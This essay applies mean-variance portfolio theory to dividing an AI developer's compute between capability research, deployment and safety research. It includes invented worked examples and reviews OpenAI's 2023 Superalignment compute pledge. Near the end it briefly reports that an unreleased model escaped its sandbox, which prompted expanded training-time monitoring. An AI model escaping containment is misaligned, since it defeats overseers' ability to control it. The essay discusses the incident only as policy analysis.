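# Mean-variance portfolio theory as a guide to dividing an AI developer's compute, and what variance misses about catastrophe

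## How mean-variance allocation works, and what it means to invest compute

Mean-variance portfolio theory is a method for dividing a fixed sum among investments whose returns are uncertain. Harry Markowitz published it in 1952, and it became a standard framework in investment management. The method describes each possible division of the money by two numbers, its expected return and the variance of its return. The investor then chooses the division with the best combination of the two.

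A company that develops advanced AI also has to divide a limited resource. It can use its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to train stronger models, support research on making models safer, or run finished models for customers, but a chip doing one of these jobs is unavailable for the others. Mean-variance theory offers a ready-made way to model this choice. How well it applies depends mostly on whether anyone can quantify the return on safety research and whether variance captures the risk of a rare, irreversible disaster.

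### Markowitz's problem

A return is the gain or loss on each unit of money invested. An expected return is the average of the possible returns, each weighted by its probability. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected the rule that investors should maximise expected return, both as a description of behaviour and as advice. Investors do diversify, and this seems sensible, but the rule never favours spreading money across securities. It puts all the money into the security with the highest expected return, and if two securities tie for the highest, any mixture of them is as good as either alone.

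The rule leaves out risk. Markowitz measured risk by variance, the average squared distance of a return from its mean. A share that is equally likely to gain 30 percent or lose 10 percent has an expected return of 10 percent. Each outcome is 20 percentage points from that mean, so the variance is 400 squared percentage points. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 20 percentage points.

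If an investor splits the money equally between two such shares, the expected return is still 10 percent, but the risk depends on how the shares move together. If they always rise and fall at the same time, the standard deviation stays at 20 percent. If they are unrelated, then half the time one gains while the other loses and the return is exactly 10 percent, so the standard deviation falls to about 14 percent. If one always gains when the other loses, the investor is certain to earn 10 percent and the standard deviation is zero.

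Covariance measures this shared movement. It is the average product of the two returns' deviations from their means, positive when the returns tend to move together and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between -1 and 1. The economics site Econlib gives the oil company Exxon and the carmaker General Motors as a pair that might move in opposite directions, since a higher oil price lifts gasoline producers' shares and depresses carmakers' shares.

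The number of holdings is therefore a poor guide to safety. Markowitz's example was a portfolio of sixty railway securities, which is less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. Suppose each railway share has a standard deviation of 20 percent and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Equal holdings in all sixty then have a standard deviation of 14.3 percent, slightly higher than that of the two unrelated shares above, and adding more railways would never bring it below 14.1 percent. Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, named this limit the "law of the average covariance".

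Some portfolios are plainly worse than others, because another division of the same money has a higher expected return with no more variance, or a lower variance with no less expected return. The remaining portfolios form the efficient frontier, which runs from the portfolio with the least variance to the one with the highest expected return. Moving along the frontier toward higher expected return means accepting more variance, so which portfolio to pick depends on how much the investor dislikes risk.

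A single formula can express that choice:

maximise μ′w − (λ/2) w′Σw, subject to w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here w lists each investment's share of the budget, and μ lists each investment's expected return. Multiplying each share by its expected return and adding the results gives μ′w, the expected return of the whole portfolio. Σ is a table with the variance of each investment on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere, and w′Σw combines these with the shares to give the portfolio's variance. λ is risk aversion, which sets how much expected return the investor will give up to reduce variance. The ½ simplifies the algebra. Markowitz also required that no share be negative.

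When λ is zero, the investor puts everything into the asset with the highest expected return. As λ grows, the best portfolio moves along the frontier towards the one with the least variance. For an investor with λ = 2, a single share of the kind described above scores 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, while the two unrelated shares together score 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. This investor would give up as much as two percentage points of expected return to hold both shares instead of one.

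At the best allocation, every investment with a positive share has the same value of μᵢ − λ(Σw)ᵢ, its expected return minus λ times its covariance with the whole portfolio. If the values differed, shifting a little money towards the investment with the higher value would raise the score. An investment with a poor expected return can therefore still get a positive share if it does well when the rest does badly.

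### When two numbers are enough

Economists usually judge choices under uncertainty by expected utility. They assign a utility to each possible outcome, weight it by the outcome's probability, and favor the option with the highest total. For a risk-averse person, each additional dollar of wealth adds less utility than the one before, so losing a sum lowers utility more than winning the same sum raises it. Markowitz accepted this standard, but ranking options by mean and variance can violate it.

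The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch made this point in 1969, and *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility* (Johnstone and Lindley, 2013) illustrates it with two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays 25 or loses 5, and ticket B pays 45 or loses 5, with equal chances in each case. Nobody should prefer A, but variance counts B's larger prize as extra risk. A has mean 10 and variance 225, while B has mean 20 and variance 625, so the formula above ranks A higher for any λ greater than 0.05.

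Mean and variance give exactly the right ranking in two situations. The first is when the investor's utility has the quadratic form u(x) = 2ax − x². Expected utility is then 2aμ − μ² − σ², where μ is the mean and σ² the variance, so nothing else about the distribution matters. But this utility peaks at x = a, beyond which more money makes the investor worse off. Johnstone and Lindley conclude that quadratic utility is coherent only if no possible payoff exceeds a, which also rules out Borch's tickets.

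In the other situation, returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) or another member of the wider elliptical family. Every portfolio's return then has the same symmetrical shape and differs only in its centre and spread, so mean and variance describe it completely. The textbook chapter *Necessary Conditions for Mean-Variance Analysis* adds that elliptical distributions can have more frequent extremes than the bell curve. But they cannot be lopsided, so they are a poor fit for an investment with modest gains in most years and a small chance of ruin.

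Markowitz thought critics made too much of both conditions. Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, calls it a common mistake to treat them as necessary when they are only sufficient. The practical test is whether someone who chooses carefully from the efficient frontier ends up close to the highest expected utility. In an interview with Morningstar Advisor (2010) he explained why he expected this to hold. For long-run investors he recommended the logarithm of one plus the return as the utility function, and a simple quadratic tracks it closely between a loss of 30 or 40 percent and a gain of 40 or 50 percent on the whole portfolio. The standard quadratic approximation to that logarithm, R − R²/2 for a return R, shows where the agreement ends:

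| Return on the whole portfolio | Logarithmic utility | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| +50% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| +40% | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| −30% | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| −40% | −0.51 | −0.48 |
| −90% | −2.30 | −1.31 |
| −99% | −4.61 | −1.48 |
| −100% | minus infinity | −1.50 |

In 1979, Haim Levy and Markowitz tested the approximation on the annual returns of 149 investment companies (recounted in Markowitz 2012, *Topics in Applied Investment Management*). They calculated each company's average utility under several utility functions and compared it with an estimate that used only the mean and variance. For logarithmic utility, the correlation between the two was 0.997. It was 0.880 for 97 individual stocks, whose annual returns vary more, and 0.998 for portfolios of five or six of those stocks. This is good evidence that the approximation works for diversified holdings of ordinary shares.

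The mean-variance approximation did worse for exponential utility. The correlation fell as risk aversion rose, to 0.949, then 0.855, then 0.447 for the most cautious investor in the test. Levy and Markowitz dismissed that last case as pathological, with some reason, because such an investor would prefer a certain 10 percent return to an even chance of no gain or an unlimited gain. But their argument is about what people want from an investment fund. Someone deciding about a disaster that could end everything might have preferences that would look extreme in a fund investor, and the approximation is weakest for extreme preferences.

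*A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice* (Whelan, 2026) relaxes the theoretical conditions further, showing that Markowitz's mix of risky assets is approximately optimal for any smooth risk-averse utility function, provided the returns and their powers have finite averages. On a century of US data, Whelan's correction for lopsided returns moves the shares of ten industries by at most four percentage points. But the result requires the higher powers of the portfolio's return to stay moderate, a more general version of Markowitz's range, and the industry data include no case of total, permanent loss.

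### What it means to invest compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan divides an AI developer's compute into three uses. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and testing. Deployment runs finished models for customers, who pay for answers, code and other work. The three shares sum to one, so a larger share for safety leaves less for capability research, deployment or both.

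Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the AI company Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In a filing that Gan quotes, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which gives some support for treating it as one supply to be divided. But the company also warns in the filing that leased or dedicated infrastructure may turn out to suit its needs poorly, so compute is probably harder to reallocate than cash.

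Real uses of compute also don't fall neatly into three categories. An example disclosure by Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, has separate entries for idle chips and for the safeguard classifiers that screen a model's traffic. Idle chips are easy to treat as an investment that returns nothing. The classifiers serve a safety purpose but run alongside deployment, so someone has to decide which category they belong in. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary of capability work too fuzzy for any classification to be perfect.

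With those reservations, the budget becomes compute instead of money, an asset is a use of compute, and a return is the value that use produces per unit of compute over some period, perhaps a year. For deployment, that value is mainly what customers pay. For capability research, it is the worth of the better models that result. For safety research, it is mainly the harm prevented, plus any spillover, meaning capability progress that the safety work also produces. The formula adds these returns, so all three must be measured in the same unit.

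The returns on different uses of compute can also covary. Capability research and deployment probably succeed or fail together, since better models attract more customers. Safety research may be worth most when capability research has gone badly wrong, which would make it a hedge, like the General Motors share in a portfolio of oil stocks. On this reasoning, a developer would fund some safety research even if its expected return were low. How much it would fund depends on μ and Σ, and on the assumptions used to estimate them.

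### Five assumptions

The first assumption is that someone can estimate the returns. Markowitz wrote that his paper "does not consider the difficult question" of how investors form their beliefs, though he suggested using past returns corrected by the judgment of practical people. Investors in shares have a long record of prices, but Palomar reports in *Portfolio Optimization* that most practitioners combine the plain formula with rules of thumb or avoid it altogether. Nobody has a comparable price record for safety research, or a series of past catastrophes from which to estimate its variance.

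The formula also assumes that returns do not depend on the amount invested. This is nearly true for a small investor, because buying a few shares barely moves their price, but not for a developer allocating compute. In Gan's main scenario, the pace of capability research grows with the square root of the compute it receives, so halving the compute leaves 71 percent of the pace, and each remaining unit achieves about 41 percent more than before. The entry in μ for capability research therefore changes with its share of compute. Safety research can also change the returns on the other two uses, by making a model safe enough to sell or by speeding up capability work.

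Mean-variance theory also assumes that variance captures the risk. This assumption can fail because variance counts good surprises as well as bad ones, as the lottery tickets show. Variance can also understate the risk of a rare, total loss. If the share from the earlier example had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all its value, its standard deviation would rise only from 20 percent to 20.3 percent.

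Variance fails more completely when a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme outcomes become rare so slowly that they dominate the total. Wealth has a heavy tail, while height has a thin one. One billionaire in a crowded stadium may own more than everyone else there combined, but nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult.

The tail index, written α, measures how heavy such a tail is. In a power-law tail, the chance of exceeding a level x is proportional to x^(−α). If wealth had an index of 1.5, for example, fortunes above 20 million would be about 35 percent as common as fortunes above 10 million. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite when α is 1 or less. Markowitz requires both to be finite for the method to apply.

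The theory also assumes that the investor bears the losses. The institution Markowitz (1991) mainly had in mind was the mutual fund, whose shareholders take both its gains and its losses. In a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible disaster such as permanent loss of human control over AI, an AI developer's shareholders would lose their money, but most of the harm would fall on people with no stake in the company. A λ based on the developer's caution doesn't account for how cautious those people are.

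Finally, the method assumes another period after a loss. An investor who loses 40 percent this year can choose a new portfolio next year, so it is reasonable to treat each year as one draw among many. A catastrophe ends the series of draws, so the useful quantity is the hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. For example, a household boiler, which can be replaced after it fails, unlike what is lost in a catastrophe, has an 11 percent chance of breaking down within a year and a 70 percent chance within ten if its hazard is 1 percent a month.

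## A lab with three uses of compute, solved by the model

This worked example applies the theory to an imaginary lab with invented inputs. With these inputs, the best split is 50 percent capability research, 45 percent deployment and 5 percent safety research, which is the split Gan assumes as a starting point for a frontier lab. Because the inputs are invented, this match is not evidence for the theory. The example is useful for showing how the best split changes when an input changes.

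| Use of compute | Expected return | Standard deviation | Correlation with capability research | Correlation with deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 44% | 60% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deployment | 12.5% | 20% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Safety research | 0% | 10% | −0.5 | 0 |

Capability research has a high average return but is risky. Deployment is less risky and tends to do well when capability research does. Safety research has an average return of zero, but it is a hedge because it tends to do well when capability research does poorly.

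### Solving for the shares

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so it is 0.06 for capability research and deployment, −0.03 for capability research and safety research, and zero for the remaining pair. The variances are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.01. The best allocation equalises expected return minus a charge for risk (λ times covariance with the portfolio). With λ = 2, shares c, d and s, and ν for the common value, the conditions are:

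Capability research: 0.44 − 2(0.36c + 0.06d − 0.03s) = ν

Deployment: 0.125 − 2(0.06c + 0.04d) = ν

Safety research: 0 − 2(−0.03c + 0.01s) = ν

The shares must also sum to one, which makes four equations in four unknowns. The solution is c = 0.50, d = 0.45, s = 0.05 and ν = 0.029.

| Use of compute | Share | Expected return | Charge for risk | Return after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 44% | 41.1% | 2.9% |
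| Deployment | 45% | 12.5% | 9.6% | 2.9% |
| Safety research | 5% | 0% | −2.9% | 2.9% |

The whole portfolio has an expected return of 27.6 percent and a standard deviation of 35.2 percent. Capability research accounts for 83 percent of the variance, so the penalty for its risk offsets nearly all of its high return.

### Safety research as a hedge

Safety research has a negative charge for risk because adding a little of it lowers the portfolio's variance. This is the only reason the lab funds it. If its correlation with capability research is zero instead of −0.5, the best split becomes 49 percent capability research, 51 percent deployment and no safety research. At that split, the other two uses each have an expected return of 2.5 percent after the charge for risk, and safety research would need an expected return of at least that much to receive any compute.

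Safety research also has to be a fairly strong hedge to get any compute, because it competes with deployment, which earns money. Its share falls to zero once its correlation with capability research rises above about −0.43. If the two tend to succeed together, as they might when the same discoveries drive both, safety research increases the lab's risk. With a correlation of +0.5, it would need an expected return of about 5.5 percent to get a share. Spillover could therefore help or hurt the case for safety research in this model, since it raises the expected return but may weaken the hedge.

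A stranger prediction is that safety research can get a larger share of compute when its returns vary more. If their standard deviation rises from 10 to 15 percent and the correlations stay the same, the safety share rises from 5 to 20 percent. If it falls below 8.6 percent, the share drops to zero, because the returns no longer swing widely enough to offset much of the loss on capability research. A research manager would probably prefer predictable results from a safety team, but a lab that values safety research only as a hedge would not.

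By its own standard, the lab gains very little from the hedge. On a budget of $10 billion, it spends 5 percent, or $500 million, on compute for safety research. Compared with the best split that includes no safety research, this is worth about as much to the lab as an extra $1 million of certain profit.

### How far the answer moves

Small changes in the inputs produce large changes in the safety share:

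| Change to the lab | Capability research | Deployment | Safety research | Expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 2) | 50% | 45% | 5% | 27.6% | 35.2% |
| Capability–safety correlation of 0 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 28.0% | 35.7% |
| Capability–safety correlation of −0.6 | 52% | 35% | 13% | 27.2% | 34.4% |
| Safety research expects 1% | 52% | 31% | 17% | 27.0% | 34.0% |
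| λ = 1.5 | 68% | 32% | 0% | 33.9% | 44.3% |
| λ = 3 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 19.8% | 24.2% |
| λ = 4 | 29% | 24% | 47% | 15.9% | 18.9% |

Raising λ from 2 to 3 increases the safety share from 5 to 33 percent. Below about 1.9 the lab funds no safety research, and below about 1.05 it puts all its compute into capability research. Two people who agree about every return and correlation could disagree sharply about the right split just because one is more cautious.

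Raising the expected return on safety research by one percentage point more than triples its share of compute. Capability research also gains slightly, because a better hedge makes its risk easier to bear. The compute for both increases comes from deployment. An expected loss of half a percentage point on safety research is enough to reduce its share to zero.

Nobody could measure the return on safety research that precisely. Suppose a lab could record the return every year, and each year's return were an independent draw from the same distribution. Even then, with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the lab would need 100 years of data to reduce the standard error of the average to one percentage point.

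A regulator who dislikes the lab's choice of λ could cap the lab's risk instead. Capping its standard deviation at 24.2 percent would produce the same split as λ = 3. *Smart Data Portfolios* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI training data, in which an institution picks the data mix with the best validated performance, subject to a regulator's cap on overall exposure.

If λ applies to the return per unit of compute, the shares do not depend on the size of the budget. A lab with twice the compute doubles all three uses, and safety research stays at 5 percent. If a fixed λ applies instead to the total return in dollars, doubling the budget has the same effect as doubling λ, and the safety share rises to 47 percent.

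### Working backwards from a split

An outsider who sees how a lab divides its compute might hope to infer what the lab believes safety research is worth. Investors have a method for this. Sharpe (1974), in *Imputing Expected Security Returns from Portfolio Composition*, works from the securities someone holds to the expected returns that would justify holding them. The practice is now called reverse optimisation, and Portfolio Optimizer's *Mean-Variance Optimization in Practice* gives the formula for an investor with a fixed budget:

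implied μ = λΣw + γ

Here γ is a constant added to every expected return, and it plays the same role as ν above. The outsider can't determine λ or γ from the split alone and needs more information. *Instructions for Reverse Optimization Worksheet* describes a tool based on Sharpe's method, in which the user supplies the correlations and the expected returns of any two assets, and those two returns must differ.

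Suppose the outsider knows that the imaginary lab expects returns of 44 percent from capability research and 12.5 percent from deployment, a gap of 31.5 percentage points. The two uses' covariances with the portfolio are 0.2055 and 0.048, a difference of 0.1575, so λ = 0.315 / 0.1575 = 2. Then γ must be 0.029 for deployment's implied return to equal 12.5 percent. With these values, the implied return on safety research is zero, which is correct.

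It is correct only because the outsider also knew the correlations. With the same split and the same two known returns, the answer changes with the assumed correlation between capability research and safety research:

| Assumed correlation | Implied expected return on safety research |
|---|---|
| −0.8 | −1.9% |
| −0.5 | 0% |
| 0 | 3.1% |
| +0.5 | 6.1% |

A 5 percent share shows that the lab values the last unit of compute in safety research as highly as the last unit elsewhere, but not how much of that value is return and how much is hedging. Safety research has no price record, so the correlation is a guess, and so is the implied return.

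Analysts often set γ to zero, which is justified, according to Portfolio Optimizer, if the investor is maximising return relative to risk. For this lab, with λ = 2, that shortcut gives implied returns of 41.1, 9.6 and −2.9 percent. The negative figure would mean that the lab expects to lose money on safety research. A share of zero is even less informative, because it only sets an upper limit on the expected return. With a zero correlation, a lab that does no safety research might expect any return up to 2.5 percent from it.

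### Returns that depend on the shares

The calculations so far assume that capability research has an expected return of 44 percent however much compute it gets. Suppose instead that its payoff grows with the square root of its compute, the relationship Gan uses for the speed of research, and that its return has a mean of 44 percent and a standard deviation of 60 percent when it receives half the budget. The last unit of compute then adds half as much as the average unit. At the old split, that last unit returns 1.45 percent after the charge for risk, compared with 2.9 percent in the other two uses, so the lab should move compute out of capability research. The best split becomes 41.6 percent capability research, 54.6 percent deployment and 3.8 percent safety research.

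The size of the budget now matters. If it doubles while returns to the other two uses stay constant, the best split becomes 51 percent capability research, 49 percent deployment and no safety research. Giving capability research the same share of a larger budget adds less risk relative to the whole, which leaves less variance to hedge. Diminishing returns also make it harder to work backwards from a split, because the split reflects the value of the last unit of compute in each use, which can be far below the average.

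The return on one use can also depend on how much compute another gets. Epoch AI notes in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that a developer can often spend ten times more compute on training and ten times less on inference (running the finished model) and get about the same performance. A lab that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could then spend 10 on each, cutting its total from 101 units to 20. Epoch AI concludes that labs should spend comparable amounts on the two. The argument favors balance without a risk term, because compute spent on each use makes the other more productive. A fixed list of expected returns leaves out this effect.

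### When safety research changes the odds

The most serious problem is that safety research may have no return of its own. Its main purpose is to change the distribution of capability research's returns by making that research less likely to go wrong.

Suppose capability research gains 74 percent with probability 0.8 and loses 76 percent with probability 0.2. Its mean return is still 44 percent and its standard deviation is still 60 percent. If putting 5 percent of compute into safety research halves the probability of failure to 0.1, the mean return on capability research rises to 59 percent and its standard deviation falls to 45 percent. With half the budget in capability research, the portfolio's expected return rises by 7.5 percentage points.

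An accountant who recorded the return on each use separately would credit this gain to capability research. Safety research would appear to have zero return, zero variance and no correlation with the other uses, so the formula would give it no compute. But if the lab gave it none, the probability of failure would go back to 0.2. The correct calculation treats the mean and variance of capability research as functions of the safety share. At the original odds, each percentage point off the probability of failure adds 0.75 points to the portfolio's expected return. Moving 1 percent of the budget into safety research would make up for the return lost elsewhere if it cut the probability of failure by only 0.04 percentage points, before counting any reduction in variance.

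Economists call this kind of spending self-protection. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced the term in 1972 and distinguished it from self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives the examples of stronger locks, which make a burglary less likely, sprinklers, which limit the damage from a fire, and good brakes, which make a car accident both less likely and less severe. By analogy, testing a model before release is mostly self-protection, while a system that lets staff shut a model down quickly is closer to self-insurance.

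The hedge in the original lab works like insurance, since it yields returns when capability research does badly. Ehrlich and Becker noted that "unlike insurance, self-protection does not redistribute income." The money spent on prevention is gone whether or not the loss occurs, and the loss is just as large if it comes, so the worst case is slightly worse than before.

Variance can miss a change in how bad the worst outcome is. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) gives the example of someone with 200 who has a 65 percent chance of losing 100. Paying 30 in advance cuts that chance to 35 percent. Average final wealth is 135 either way, and the variance is also the same, so a mean-variance investor is indifferent. But paying changes the possible outcomes from 200 or 100 to 170 or 70. Someone who especially dislikes bad extremes, a preference economists call downside risk aversion,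 would not pay.

The link between caution and safety spending also becomes less clear. In the original lab, a higher λ produced much more safety research. But Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that a more risk-averse person may spend less on self-protection. Later work that Peter surveys found that greater risk aversion raises this spending only if the probability of loss is below a threshold, which depends on the preferences of the people being compared. Courbage and colleagues report that the threshold is one half under quadratic utility, which fits mean-variance theory exactly. The variance of a yes-or-no loss is greatest when its probability is one half, so prevention lowers the variance of an unlikely loss and can raise the variance of a likely one.

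This is mildly reassuring for safety research if the failure it prevents is unlikely, because more caution should then lead to more prevention. Timing may also help. When the probability of loss is around one half and a person pays for prevention while facing the risk, downside risk aversion reduces spending. Mario Menegatti found in 2009 that the effect reverses if the person pays a period earlier. Much safety research comes before the danger it addresses, so his result is probably more relevant. Even so, no single measure of caution can predict who will spend more on prevention. Peter describes a proof by George Sweeney and Randolph Beard that, for any two people who maximise expected utility, there is one prevention technology on which the first spends more and another on which the second does.

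Gan's model assumes that safety research is self-protection. The research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard at every later date, and it has no separate return. It also has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan's regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe and does not consider variance.

### Other models of the trade-off

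Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argues for diversification within safety research. Since nobody knows what advanced AI systems will look like, she argues, different teams should work from different assumptions so that at least some turn out to be right. Diversification here makes success more likely, whereas in Markowitz's mean-variance theory it only reduces risk. Suppose ten approaches each have a 10 percent chance of working, and one success is enough. If they all depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance of success is 10 percent. If they are independent, it is 65 percent.

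Donors who plan to fund safety research can apply the theory to their savings through mission hedging. They buy assets that should rise in value if AI advances faster than expected, such as shares in AI companies, because that is when money for safety research may be worth most. A good enough hedge is hard to find because share prices also respond to interest rates, competition and the rest of a company's business. An asset with a correlation of 0.5 with AI progress can offset at most 25 percent of the variance in that progress, and one with a correlation of 0.2 at most 4 percent. A donor could easily give up more in expected return than such a hedge is worth.

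The imaginary lab also has no competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models several firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence. Splitting the same total resources among more firms moves them toward speed and makes disaster more likely if someone succeeds. Beyond a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for it. A low safety share might therefore reflect pressure from rivals, and someone inferring a lab's beliefs from its split would mistake that pressure for a low opinion of safety research.

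Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, has a simpler model of how developers choose. In its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a developer will sacrifice only a limited amount of an AI system's usefulness for safety, and it adopts the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can either develop techniques that provide the same safety with less loss of usefulness or persuade the developer to sacrifice more. In the imaginary lab, these roughly correspond to a higher return on safety research and a higher λ. Both increase the safety share, but the better return raises capability research's share to 52 percent, while λ = 3 lowers it to 36 percent.

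Redwood Research thinks the model fits two kinds of developer. The first shares the outsider's concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. If extra speed brings diminishing benefits, this developer will spend more on safety as it becomes more capable, although the effect is weaker in practice because advances leak to other companies. The second kind cares less about the risks but will make concessions up to some limit, for example to keep employees who threaten to quit. If those employees choose the concessions, they will pick the measures that do the most good within that limit.

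The model works poorly when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs about what is safe, such as regulators, the public or badly informed staff. The developer then adopts the least burdensome measures that satisfy them, which may do little for safety. Redwood Research considers this case plausibly more important than the simple compromise. Such pressure also makes a developer's use of compute weaker evidence of its beliefs, since a share chosen to satisfy critics mainly reflects what they can see and will accept.

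## OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team would lead the work under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute, and they hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months.

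### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power...* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. All of them said the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's share came through the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request more between reviews, but managers routinely turned the team down. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

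Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But Leike said much the same under his own name when he resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Exactly what OpenAI had promised is less clear. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate the 20 percent. The pledge could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. The last reading is the most favorable to OpenAI, and it fits the team's plan to use the most compute at the end. OpenAI had also promised the compute to a research problem that it expected many teams to work on, so the Superalignment team's budget alone can't show how much of the pledge the company met.

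### A fifth of a past stock

Even if kept in full, OpenAI's pledge would soon have covered only a small part of the company's compute, because it applied to compute secured by July 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years.

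If the 2023 figure is the base, 20 percent of it is 20,600 H100-equivalents:

| Reading of the pledge | H100-equivalents | Share at end of 2023 | Share at end of 2024 | Share at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock, every year | 20,600 | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock, every year | 5,150 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

OpenAI would have needed to give this work about 349,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 to keep the share at 20 percent. The pledge runs until mid-2027, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to roughly tripling its compute spending in 2026. If its compute also triples, 20,600 H100-equivalents will be about 0.4 percent of the total by the end of 2026.

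The 1.2 percent figure is approximate. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, so the share could be between 0.9 and 1.6 percent. The share is larger when measured in power instead of computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's data centres used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so a fifth of the earlier figure is 2.1 percent of the later one.

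The biggest uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by "secured". OpenAI rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so it may have been counting chips that were under contract but not yet installed. Even if by July 2023 it had already secured all the compute it was using at the end of 2024, the pledge would come to 77,000 H100-equivalents, only 4.4 percent of its compute at the end of 2025.

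### Safety compute since 2024

OpenAI said it had folded the team's researchers into its broader research arm, as Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. *Hello World*, a post on the company's alignment research blog, describes alignment and safety research as "the shared work of many teams". This arrangement may well help the research, but it makes the share of compute that goes to safety harder to measure.

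The safety work is also hard to classify. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and was key to the early AI assistants. A company could reasonably count the compute used for it as either safety or capability research. If the two do advance together, safety research has a large spillover but is probably a weak hedge.

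In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20 percent figure, which is easy to confuse with the pledge. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources towards safety. The company also expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. The company did not say how much of its total compute it monitors, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If it monitored a tenth of its compute, the monitoring would use 2 percent of the total.

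OpenAI has also published some evidence on where compute goes when a safety rule blocks its usual use. On August 7 the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable class of model, because of signs that it might have critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the chips allocated to Astra in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59 percent over the following week. Allocation to other models rose by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop, so total allocation fell by only about 2 percent. Some of the redirected compute may have gone to safety experiments, but OpenAI describes the pattern as researchers finding other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. Restricting one kind of capability research therefore doesn't guarantee more compute for safety research, whereas reserving a share for it would.

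### Fixed shares and the model

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in Science by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving customers. A third of the research half would be a sixth of the total, or about 290,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is 14 times the 20,600 in the pledge. The conversion is rough because research budgets also pay for salaries and the paper's proposal covers more than safety research.

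In the imaginary lab with three uses of compute, giving safety a third of research compute is the best choice when λ is about 2.5. The lab then puts 42 percent of its compute into capability research, 37 percent into deployment and 21 percent into safety research. For this lab, demanding a fifth of all compute for safety is therefore nearly the same as demanding a third of research compute. But the model gives no general reason to choose either number, because the best share changes whenever the lab revises λ, an expected return or a correlation.

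A fixed share does not adjust to such revisions. The one-third rule would set aside the same share of compute even if researchers found a much better way to test models, or evidence that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

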